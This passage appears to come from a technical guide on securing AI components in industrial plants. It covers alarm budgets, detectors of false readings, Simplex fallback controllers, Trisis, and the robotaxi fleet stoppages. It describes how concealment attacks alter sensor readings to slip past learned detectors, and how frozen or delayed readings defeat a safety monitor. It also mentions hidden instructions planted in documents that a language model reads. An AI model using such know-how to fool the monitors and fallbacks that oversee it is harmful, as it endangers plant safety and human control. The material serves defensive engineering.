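| Device agent | Processes, files and logins on one computer | The computer's speed, or legitimate work that it blocks | Controllers that can't run it; unsupported operating systems |
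| Learned baseline | Unusual behaviour, including kinds nobody foresaw | Operators' attention, through false alarms | Too few records of rare operating modes |
| Written rules | Breaches of known limits and sequences | Operators' attention, if a rule is wrong | Nobody knows exactly how the equipment should behave |

### Ten true alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose the water plant's network produces one million events a day, and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

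True alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the detector's specifications look excellent. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Catching every malicious event would add only one true alarm every ten days, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% would eliminate 990 false alarms a day.

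The number of false alarms also depends on how often a detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) considers detectors that judge a plant's readings every 30 seconds. At 2,880 decisions a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms daily, which a control room might tolerate.

Requiring two detectors to agree can also help. If two detectors with the accuracy in the example made independent errors, they would agree on about 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm a day. In practice, the same maintenance job may set off a false alarm in both, so the improvement will be smaller.

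False alarms waste time. They can also distract operators and lead to further human error, according to the December 2025 guidance on AI from CISA and its partners. An operator who has seen 99 false alarms is also likely to dismiss the next alarm, even if it is real.

If an anomaly detector stopped the plant automatically at every alarm, three false alarms a day, each followed by a two-hour restart, would keep the plant down for six hours a day and reduce its availability to 75%. An intruder could also shut the plant down just by sending a suspicious-looking reading. The detector should therefore normally alert a person, and the separate safety system should stop the equipment when it crosses a physical limit.

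### How physical measurements expose false readings

An intruder who sends a valid command from the right computer may leave nothing unusual in the network traffic, but the command still changes the physical process. Some detectors therefore monitor measurements of the process itself.

Suppose the pump delivers 50 litres a second to the water tank, the town draws 40, and the tank's floor area is 20 square metres. The extra 10 litres a second should raise the level by 3 centimetres a minute. If the level sensor keeps reporting 2.5 metres, something is wrong. The detector calculates

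residual = measured value − predicted value

and raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold.

An engineer can write this prediction by hand for one tank. A learned detector can infer such relationships from past records for hundreds of sensors, without being given details such as the tank's floor area. One common type, an autoencoder, compresses all the readings into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. It is trained on normal combinations of readings, so an unfamiliar combination usually produces a larger reconstruction error.

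An intruder who can alter several readings may be able to keep the detector's reconstruction error small. Erba, Taormina and colleagues demonstrated this in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). Their autoencoder used readings from 82 sensors in WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. It flagged 68% of the moments under attack, with a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker who knew how the detector worked cut the detection rate to 12% by altering the readings of only four sensors.

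Attackers who didn't know the detector's internals could train their own model to make suspicious readings look normal. With control of all 82 sensors, they cut detection to 31%. Replaying old readings was less reliable. In a simulated network with 43 sensors, replay increased detection unless the attacker replaced the readings from at least 40 sensors, because the old readings didn't match the live ones.

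Erba and colleagues also tried the attacks on the running testbed. The detector raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, then caught four of five physical manipulations. It caught none of the five when the attacker altered the readings as well.

### Do results from the SWaT testbed carry over?

Many newer studies use SWaT, a room-sized water-treatment testbed in Singapore. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), its data set covers 11 days, with 36 attacks in the last four, and records 51 sensor and actuator values every second.

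*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on this data. A simple autoencoder caught about 80% of the attack samples, and its published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. Around 95% of its alarms were true, but only because attacks made up 12% of the samples. If ten samples in a million were malicious, the same detector would raise about eight true alarms and 5,600 false ones.

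The researchers then added attack samples to the training data as if they were normal. Adding 1% halved the score of the detector that had performed best on clean data, from 0.88 to 0.44 on a scale that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even with 10% added.

A detector can also fail on later data from the same testbed. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the residuals of five detectors and set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. At the same thresholds, the four neural-network detectors flagged 78% to 80% of moments in normal data from the test period. The fifth detector, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal records, flagged 1.3%. The study doesn't identify the physical cause, but *DAICS* (2020)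 found that some SWaT devices, including a backup pump, behave differently in the training and test periods.

Updating the detector's baseline for normal behaviour, the obvious remedy, can make it worse at detecting attacks. Shi and colleagues tried updates that used the previous 12 hours of data and paused when alarms were unusually frequent. Before the updates, GeCo gave a randomly chosen attack moment in SWaT a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one 89% of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 52%, little better than chance. A long attack can become part of the baseline, as with the adaptive vibration alarm described earlier.

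Blakely compared a simulated chemical process with a real liquid-sodium test loop at Argonne National Laboratory, adding the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from both and allowing each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the share of disturbed moments that the best detector of each type flagged.

| Disturbance | Older statistical methods, simulator | Older statistical methods, real loop | Neural networks, simulator | Neural networks, real loop |
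|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drifts and drops out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop becomes unstable | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Flow oscillates artificially | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small, plausible set-point changes | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Old readings replace live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A detector can notice an attack without flagging every moment of it, so 10% isn't necessarily a failure. The attacks weren't designed to evade the detectors, and the loop ran steadily almost all the time. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. The two processes also differ, so the move from simulation to reality may not explain the whole drop.

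Simple limit alarms, which go off when a reading leaves its permitted range, raised no false alarms on the real loop but missed most disturbances, even severe ones.

SWaT scores are therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a working plant. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies installed a SWaT-trained detector in one. However, *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) also notes that learned detectors for chemical processes remain largely unvalidated on real industrial data. A plant should first run a new detector in shadow mode on its own data, through every operating mode, and count the alarms. It can then add artificial disturbances to a copy of its records, as Blakely did, to estimate what the detector would miss.

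Detection speed also matters. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested two detectors against a simulated attack. Each detector's threshold was just above the highest value from attack-free runs, so neither gave false alarms in those runs. One detector raised an alarm shortly after the attack began, but the other took much longer. Both count as successes when calculating a detection rate, even though the second alarm might come after the tank has overflowed.

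### What to log for an AI component

CISA and its partners advise operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with the time of each. For the water plant's maintenance model, each entry should contain the original vibration reading, the estimate, and the versions of the model and its settings. It should also record what happened next, such as the work order and who approved it.

A language model's log should include the text the model read, because that is where an investigator would find a hidden instruction. The log should also include every request the model sent to other software.

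If an AI component can change a set point, the plant needs to record both the request and the value the controller applied. If the set point rises to 5 metres and the AI's log contains no such request, someone may have sent the command directly to the controller. An old controller may keep no log, but passive monitoring can supply the missing record. The clocks used for the two records also have to agree, since a five-second error makes it hard to match commands that arrive every second.

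Raw readings rarely take up enough storage to justify deleting them immediately. The generator sensors in the earlier example produce 6.4 megabits a second, or about 69 gigabytes a day and 2 terabytes a month. A plant could keep everything for a month and the data around each alarm for longer. As with the records of privileged accounts, it should keep a copy of the log where an intruder on the AI server can't change it.

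### Attack, broken sensor, process change or model drift?

An anomaly alarm shows only that something is unusual. The most useful next step is to compare the suspicious reading with an independent measurement.

| Likely cause | What independent measurements show | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a reading | They contradict the reported value | The value at the sensor differs from the value in the historian; an unexplained login or command |
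| Failing sensor | They contradict one sensor and agree with each other | The sensor's own display is also wrong; readings freeze, jump or drift |
| Process change | They confirm the reading | A work order, a new product or a backup pump in use |
| Model drift | They confirm the reading, and the equipment is healthy | The model's errors have grown since a lasting change in the process |

A process change often causes model drift, so the two can appear together. An attack can also cause a real physical change, in which case the independent measurements will confirm the reading, and staff have to check who ordered the change.

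The water tank's level sensor has reported 2.5 metres for ten minutes, while the flow meter readings imply that the level has risen to 2.8. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would read about 24.5 kilopascals at 2.5 metres and 27.5 at 2.8. If it reads 27.5, the level reading is false. A technician then checks the sensor's own display. If the display shows 2.8 metres, something changed the value on its way to the historian, which suggests an attack or a configuration error. If it shows 2.5, the sensor has probably failed, although someone may have tampered with it.

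Like the float switch, the pressure gauge is most useful if it doesn't depend on the controller. The same idea works in hospitals. If an infusion pump reports that it has delivered 200 millilitres, the bag should be about 200 grams lighter.

Physical plausibility checks must be worded carefully to avoid false alarms. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) uses three rules for water treatment, which flag a running pump with no change in tank level, an open valve with no flow, and a sensor whose reading stays frozen when a pump or valve changes state. The first rule would cause a false alarm at any tank where inflow equalled outflow. Comparing the measured level with the level predicted from the two flows avoids this, but the prediction depends on the accuracy of the flow meters. If each meter in the tank example can be wrong by 1%, the predicted level can be off by about 16 centimetres after an hour. An intruder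 who changes the level reading more slowly than that could evade this check.

*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can tell the causes apart in a simulated water network. Each method received the results of consistency checks, such as whether a pump's reported status matched its flow. The cyberattacks all involved some form of concealment, and a set of handwritten rules recognised only 32% of them. Jev, an AI model that chooses from a fixed list of causes in about a second, recognised 34% without training on past incidents. A conventional classifier reached 87% after training on 200 labelled events, 50 of them attacks, but few utilities have records of that many attacks.

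Jev was more useful for dismissing false alarms. In a small test on another set of simulated data, it cut the false-positive rate of a rule-based alarm from 25.6% to 7.0%, and the combination still caught 81.2% of attacks. But dismissing alarms can hide real attacks. In one test that included attacks resembling ordinary events, Jev and the handwritten rules both classified the same 76 of 200 cases as harmless, and 21 of those were attacks. Both methods used the same sensor data, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than a separate gauge or a technician's visit to the tank would have been.

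## Safety limits and fallback when the AI fails

Detectors miss some attacks, and AI components also make mistakes without being attacked. Equipment that can hurt people therefore has to stay safe while the AI is wrong and nobody has noticed. It needs firm limits on what the AI can do and a fallback, meaning a person, procedure or simpler controller that takes over when the AI can't be trusted. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to update their safety procedures with ways to bypass or replace the AI.

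### The Simplex design

Suppose the water company lets a learned controller run the pump for a taller storage tank, whose water level must never exceed 10 metres. The controller forecasts demand and electricity prices and fills the tank when power is cheap. This saves money, but nobody can prove that the controller will never overfill the tank.

A design from the 1990s called Simplex lets the company use the learned controller anyway. Engineers first used it to test new controllers and install updates on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one and a monitor that chooses between them. At the tank, the following cycle repeats every few seconds:

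1. The sensor reports the water level.
2. The learned controller proposes a pump speed.
3. The simple controller works out its own command, which at high levels is always to stop the pump.
4. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the level below 10 metres if it took over now.
5. If there is enough margin, the monitor passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the simple controller's command.

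The company then has to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller work, which is feasible because both are small programs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) says the design keeps the plant under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the AI does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. At the tank, for example, it can ignore electricity prices. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler backup controller in an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. It performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull on the stick.

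### When to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable ones, where the simple controller can still prevent a breach. A level of 9.9 metres with the pump at full speed is admissible but not recoverable, because the pump can't stop in time. The monitor has to switch before the tank reaches such a state. For the tank, the rule is

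L_switch = L_max − rτ

where L_max is the limit, r is the fastest rate at which the water can rise and τ is the response time. If the water can rise by 0.02 metres a second and the response takes 30 seconds, control passes to the simple controller at 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.4 metres.

The response time has to include every delay. The 30 seconds might consist of 5 seconds between readings, 5 for the monitor and the network, and 20 for the pump to run down. The calculation also has to use the fastest rate at which the water could rise, even if it normally rises more slowly. If the AI can start a second pump that doubles the rate to 0.04 metres a second, a switch at 9.4 metres would let the water reach 10.6 metres, so the switch would have to be at 8.8 metres instead.

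Because of this caution, the AI can't use the top 60 centimetres of the tank. A pump that stops faster would recover some of that space. A monitor that calculates at every step which levels the water could reach next might also recover some. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this method, called real-time reachability, which works only if the calculation finishes in time.

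The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller keeps control forever after a switch. The paper describes a version that can return control to a neural network and retrain it after a mistake, and tests it on an artificial pancreas, among other cases. If the water company returned control as soon as the level fell below 9.4 metres, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds, so the return level should be well below that, perhaps 8.5 metres. An automatic return is also risky if an intruder caused the bad commands, because it puts the intruder back in control. For a tank, it seems better to wait until an engineer has looked at the records.

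Each system needs its own switching rule. The rule for a tank can be one line of arithmetic, but a monitor in a car would have to recognise that the lane ahead is closed. That may take another learned model, which could be as hard to prove safe as the controller it supervises. Simplex therefore suits pumps and valves much better than driving in city traffic.

### How a false reading defeats the monitor

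The switching rule works only if the level reading is accurate. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too low, the real level is 9.7 metres when it shows 9.4, and the water reaches 10.3 metres before the pump stops.

An intruder can do more harm by freezing the reading at 9 metres. The monitor then never switches to the simple controller, and at the fastest rate the water passes the limit 50 seconds later. Switching by hand wouldn't help, because the simple controller uses the same reading and would keep pumping.

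An intruder could also delay the messages without changing the reading. If the response takes 60 seconds instead of 30, the water reaches 10.6 metres. The monitor can guard against this by switching to the fallback whenever a reading is late. It can detect a false reading that arrives on time only if it has another measurement to compare it with.

### Separate sensors, logic and access

The tank therefore still needs a float switch. The switch cuts the pump's power directly, so the only delay is the 20 seconds the pump takes to run down. The water can rise 40 centimetres in that time. If engineers mount the switch at 9.5 metres, the water rises no higher than 9.9 metres.

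The float has to be a separate sensor with its own cable, or the frozen reading would disable it too.

The safety system's logic (the device and program that decide when to act) also has to be separate. If it ran on the same controller as the AI's monitor, a single crash or faulty update could stop both. A float switch needs no software, but a refinery's safety system has to combine many pressure and temperature readings, so it uses dedicated safety controllers.

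Separate access is the easiest part of keeping the control and safety systems apart to overlook. The two can have different sensors and hardware but still accept the same engineer's password from the same laptop. An intruder who gets hold of that laptop can mislead the control system and also raise the safety limit. The safety system should have its own accounts and engineering computer, and it should not be reachable from the AI server. An AI agent should not have a login on the safety system, whatever its other permissions.

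As an invented example, suppose the control system lets the water rise too high once every 10 years, and the float switch fails to work one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows once every 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of the control system's failures also disable the float switch, perhaps because they share a power supply. The tank then overflows about once every 168 years. Even a switch that never failed on its own would only raise this to 200 years. The 5% could be far too low if an intruder looks for whatever the two systems share.

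### The Trisis attack of 2017

In August 2017, malware called Trisis, or Triton, attacked Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. It was the first malware to target a safety system directly, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The security company FireEye found that the attackers had gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and used it to try to reprogram the controllers.

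According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the attempt failed when the new code didn't pass a validation check, so the safety system shut the process down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. SecurityWeek reports that a US indictment describes two emergency shutdowns. CISA says the refinery was closed for several days.

According to a US Justice Department statement quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, the attackers designed the software "to prevent the refinery's safety systems from functioning". This would have let them cause damage and injuries. CISA's *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector* links them to a Russian research institute. The FBI warned in March 2022 that the group was still targeting energy companies (*TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global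 Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*). None of these accounts mentions AI.

The safety system did its job in one sense, because it stopped the refinery when its own program failed a check. But a fault in the attackers' code triggered that shutdown, not a dangerous pressure or temperature. If the code had passed the check, the refinery could have kept running without a working safety system, and staff might not have found out until they needed it.

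The refinery had separate safety controllers, but the attackers could reach the computer that programmed them. A front-panel key switch gives some protection against this if staff use it properly. The outcome also depended on the refinery being able to shut down safely, since a shutdown could have hurt someone if the equipment had to keep running.

### AI that can only tighten a limit

CISA and its partners say language models should be kept out of OT safety decisions mainly because a model may invent a plausible but false answer, and staff who act on it could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. The agencies also warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for plants, and say that people are ultimately responsible for safety.

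A much narrower role seems defensible, although the guidance doesn't propose it. The AI could be allowed to make a limit stricter but never looser. Suppose a learned model notices that the pump at the tall tank is taking longer to stop, and asks for control to pass to the simple controller at 9.1 metres instead of 9.4. Ordinary software would then use

switching level = the lower of 9.4 and the AI's value

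If the model is wrong, or an intruder controls it and requests 9.9 metres, the level stays at 9.4 metres. The worst the AI can do is make the plant switch too early and lose some storage, so the safety case doesn't depend on the model. When the model is right, the company benefits from the earlier switch.

Too much caution can be harmful. If an intruder sets the target water level to zero, the pump never runs, and the town eventually runs out of water for its fire hydrants. So the software also needs a lower limit, such as 8 metres. Similarly, when a drug dose has to stay within a range, lowering the maximum too far could leave the patient with less than the minimum.

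If the AI lowers the switching level every time the pump slows, engineers may also stop checking whether 9.4 metres is still safe without that adjustment. They should set and test the fixed limit as if the AI didn't exist.

### Equipment that has to keep working

Equipment is fail-safe if it goes to a safe state, often by stopping, when something breaks, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. The table gives a possible fallback for each of five systems.

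| System controlled by AI | If it simply stops | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pump that fills a tank | The town uses the stored water for a few hours | Stop the pump and call an operator |
| Pump that cools a furnace | The furnace overheats | An ordinary controller runs the pump at a fixed high speed |
| Infusion pump that maintains blood pressure | The patient's blood pressure may fall dangerously | Continue at the last rate a clinician approved, and sound an alarm |
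| Drone | It falls | A simpler controller lands it |
| Robotaxi on a freeway | Another vehicle may hit it | The car drives itself to the shoulder or an exit |

Fail-operational equipment costs more because its fallback must keep controlling the equipment after the AI fails. If a furnace takes 12 hours to cool, its backup controller needs 12 hours of power and a sensor that still works. If the fallback is a person, that person needs practice. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

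For self-driving cars, the usual fallback is a "minimal risk condition", a stopped state that makes a crash less likely. For the 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven US companies about their remote staff. Several said their vehicles are often designed to reach this condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they can't contact a remote assistant in time. As the report notes, this assumes the car can pull over without the assistant's help.

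The definition doesn't rule out stopping in a bad place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has argued for four years that it should include a minimum standard. In his view, a system that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over, instead of Level 4. In two large stoppages, many cars stopped in the road at once. No official account of either describes an attack.

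### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire caused the San Francisco power cut, during which Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote assistants to answer their confirmation requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

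A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so the 1,593 long stops the company logged average about two per car. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says that staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases and that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

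City staff couldn't easily get help either. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. A Waymo manager said at the same hearing that the company hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that outside experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. The blackout did affect mobile networks, but Waymo blames the backlog of requests. This is the company's own explanation, though the long waits on its emergency line are also consistent with having too few staff to handle the calls.

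Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete, because the software also made the cars request human input. Waymo's cars no longer need to do this at dark signals during a regional outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

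### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Much less is known about the stoppage in Wuhan, in central China, where the technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. of cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

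Some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

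Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated, without giving a source, that the cars had stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. By early September, Baidu still hadn't published the cause or explained what it had fixed. A lost connection is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

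China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and gradually resumed after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In August, some Wuhan residents could again hail Apollo Go cars in outlying districts. In November, local officials said the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

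A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, covers this kind of failure. 凤凰网 reports that when communication is unstable or remote help fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems and can't leave it to remote staff. If Wuhan's cars did stop because they lost their cloud connection, this rule would require Baidu to change how they respond.

### A queue for remote help

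An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a remote-help service can fall behind. A company has 1,000 robotaxis and 25 remote assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 50. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, so the assistants receive 25 requests a minute and are idle half the time.

If the power then fails, each car meets a doubtful junction every six minutes. The assistants receive 167 requests a minute but clear only 50, so the backlog grows by 117 a minute. After five minutes, 585 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost 12 minutes for an answer.

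The backlog eventually grows more slowly because stopped cars don't reach new junctions. It levels off when only 300 cars are moving, since they send 50 requests a minute and the assistants can keep up. The other 700 cars are stationary, and each request takes about 14 minutes to answer. Connection speed makes almost no difference, since Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds between its cars and its assistants.

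The wait can grow longer if a junction changes while the car is waiting, because the assistant may then need a minute to understand the scene instead of 30 seconds. At that rate, the assistants clear only 25 requests a minute, and the backlog rises to 850 cars, with a wait of 34 minutes. Smith suspects that parts of the industry manage these queues badly, which can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage. He also noticed that some Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer may matter as much as their speed.

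Hurrying the remote assistants isn't a good remedy, because the car may follow a wrong answer. All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Why the whole fleet can fail together

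The company in the example based its staffing on ordinary days, when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, such as a blocked road or a confusing delivery van. On those days, 25 people can comfortably serve 1,000 cars. In a blackout, all the cars meet the same unusual condition while running the same software, so they all need help at about the same time. If they also share one cloud service or mobile network, a fault there can cut them all off from help at once, however many assistants are on duty.

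Human drivers also face the dark traffic lights, but each decides independently how to respond. The same weakness could appear outside transport. A vendor that supports AI controllers at 200 plants might normally need only a few engineers, but a faulty update could make every plant call for help on the same morning.

More staff would help, but the company would need 84 assistants to keep up with 167 requests a minute, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the need for help is much more effective. If the cars could handle four out of five dark junctions by themselves, they would send only about 33 requests a minute, which the original 25 assistants could clear. The company would have to show that the cars can cross those junctions safely, since it presumably had a reason for requiring them to ask for help.

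Cars also need a local fallback for when no answer comes, such as driving slowly to the nearest legal parking space. The company can test this by cutting the connection to some of its cars on a closed track and recording where they stop. The test should include elevated roads and blocked junctions, where a car may be unable to reach a parking space.

Early action matters most once a real outage begins. If the company parks 700 of its 1,000 cars in the first few minutes, the remaining 300 send 50 requests a minute and can keep driving. If it waits until the queue levels off, about 700 cars are already stopped in the road, and the assistants need another 21 minutes to get them all moving, even if the power comes back at that moment.

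## Responding to an attack while the service continues

When malware infects an office laptop, the IT department usually disconnects it, switches it off, wipes it and reinstalls everything from a standard copy. The employee borrows another laptop in the meantime.

At a water plant, the usual office response of disconnecting, switching off and rebuilding a compromised computer could do more damage than the intruder. If the computer runs the operators' screens, disconnecting it leaves them unable to monitor the plant. Switching it off erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder. To rebuild it, engineers need the control software, a valid licence and the plant's own settings, none of which are in a standard office disk image.

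CISA and its partners warn in their April 2026 guidance on zero trust that cutting off OT systems too aggressively can stop production or cause a safety incident. They want security staff and operators to agree which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. A better first step may be "soft segmentation", which restricts traffic at a carefully chosen point in the network. For example, if a city no longer trusts the server that adjusts its traffic lights, it could disconnect the server and let each junction run on timings stored in its own controller.

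The right response also depends on which systems the intruder has reached. The agencies suggest that a plant may need to shut down if the intruder is in the safety system's network, because losing money is better than risking an injury. If the intruder has reached only an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the plant may reasonably keep running.

### How lost hospital systems harm patients

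The best evidence that losing computer systems can kill people comes from ransomware attacks, in which attackers encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) combined data on ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It compared changes at attacked hospitals with changes at other hospitals.

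Hospitals often turn ambulances away during an attack, which changes the mix of new patients, so the researchers measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. About 3 in 100 such patients normally die in hospital, but about 4 in 100 died during an attack. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

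The numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect may also differ for younger patients, and claims data can't show which lost system caused a death.

In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two most affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 procedures, according to NHS England. A year later, King's College Hospital said a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

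The effects on privacy took even longer to emerge. Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reports that two years after the attack, another NHS trust confirmed that its patients' data had been stolen.

All this evidence concerns ordinary hospital IT, not attacks on AI. It does show that patients can die when information arrives late, even if nobody has tampered with a medical device.

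### A suspected compromise at the tall tank

Suppose it is 2 a.m. on 1 June at the water company's tall tank, where a learned controller runs the pump. The controller is commanding full speed while electricity is at its most expensive, which it has never done before. The log shows that someone used the vendor's account to log in to the AI server 20 minutes earlier, and the vendor says none of its staff are working.

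CISA and its partners want plans to specify who has authority to disconnect systems and when they should do it. A company's plan might start with the least disruptive steps.

| Step | Who decides | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the AI's commands to the pump and let the simple controller take over | Shift supervisor | Savings on electricity |
| 2. Close the vendor's remote access | Shift supervisor | Help from the vendor |
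| 3. Disconnect the AI server from the network but leave it on | Security lead, with the supervisor's agreement | Every other forecast the server makes |
| 4. Disconnect the plant from the office network | Plant manager | Remote monitoring and business reports |
| 5. Stop the plant | Plant manager, or the supervisor if danger is immediate | The water supply, once the tanks are empty |

The supervisor should block the commands at the gateway or the pump controller, because an intruder who controls the AI server could ignore a request to stop. A technician should also check the water level at the tank itself, since the simple controller relies on the same sensor as the AI.

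The supervisor doesn't need proof before taking the first step, because switching off the AI is cheap at any plant that can run without it. In an invented example, the AI saves $300 a day and an overflow would cost $200,000. Switching the AI off for a week costs $2,100, which is worthwhile if the chance of preventing an overflow is above about 1%.

In this case the company stops after step 3. Pumping and water treatment continue, and the alarms and float switch still work. The company would go on to step 4 if commands were also coming from another computer, or if the pump controller's program no longer matched the saved copy.

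Once the tank is under control, the security team can collect evidence. It first copies the AI server's memory, because a restart would erase it, and then copies the disk. Copying a 500-gigabyte disk at 100 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes. The team also saves the model, its settings, the login records and the commands that reached the pump, and writes down every action staff took. It keeps these copies away from the server.

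Someone also has to review what the AI did before the alarm. If the intruder had access for weeks, planners may have postponed repairs because of false forecasts. A hospital in the same position would need radiologists to reread scans that its software had marked as clear.

A robotaxi company can't start with step 1, because the AI is driving. It could stop accepting new trips, close the channels for updates and remote advice, and bring the cars to places where they can park. That works only if the cars can still drive safely without those channels.

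### Restoring more than the model file

The company now has to restore the AI. Replacing the model file with a clean copy will not fix the problem if its source lies outside the model.

| Part of the system | How it could bring the problem back |
|---|---|
| Settings | The intruder raised the highest water level the AI may aim for |
| Stored data | The model retrains on false readings and learns the same mistake again |
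| Documents | A language model rereads a manual that contains a hidden instruction |
| Surrounding software | A changed library alters the model's answers or lets the intruder back in |
| Accounts and keys | The intruder logs in again with the vendor's stolen password |
| The pump controller | The intruder changed its program while the AI server had access to it |

The company therefore needs to restore all these parts to their state before the intrusion, which may have happened long before anyone noticed it. Suppose the records show that the intruder first logged in on 10 March, and the company makes a backup on the first of each month. The copies from April, May and June may all contain the intruder's changes, so the last safe copy is from 1 March. If engineers fitted a new pump in April, they have to enter its settings again and retest the system.

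*State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a survey by the training company SANS Institute, found that about 17% of industrial incidents went undetected for more than a month (Christopher, 2025). A company that keeps backups for only a month would have no safe copy from before such an incident. Only about 70 respondents had an incident, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that some backups need to be kept for a year or more.

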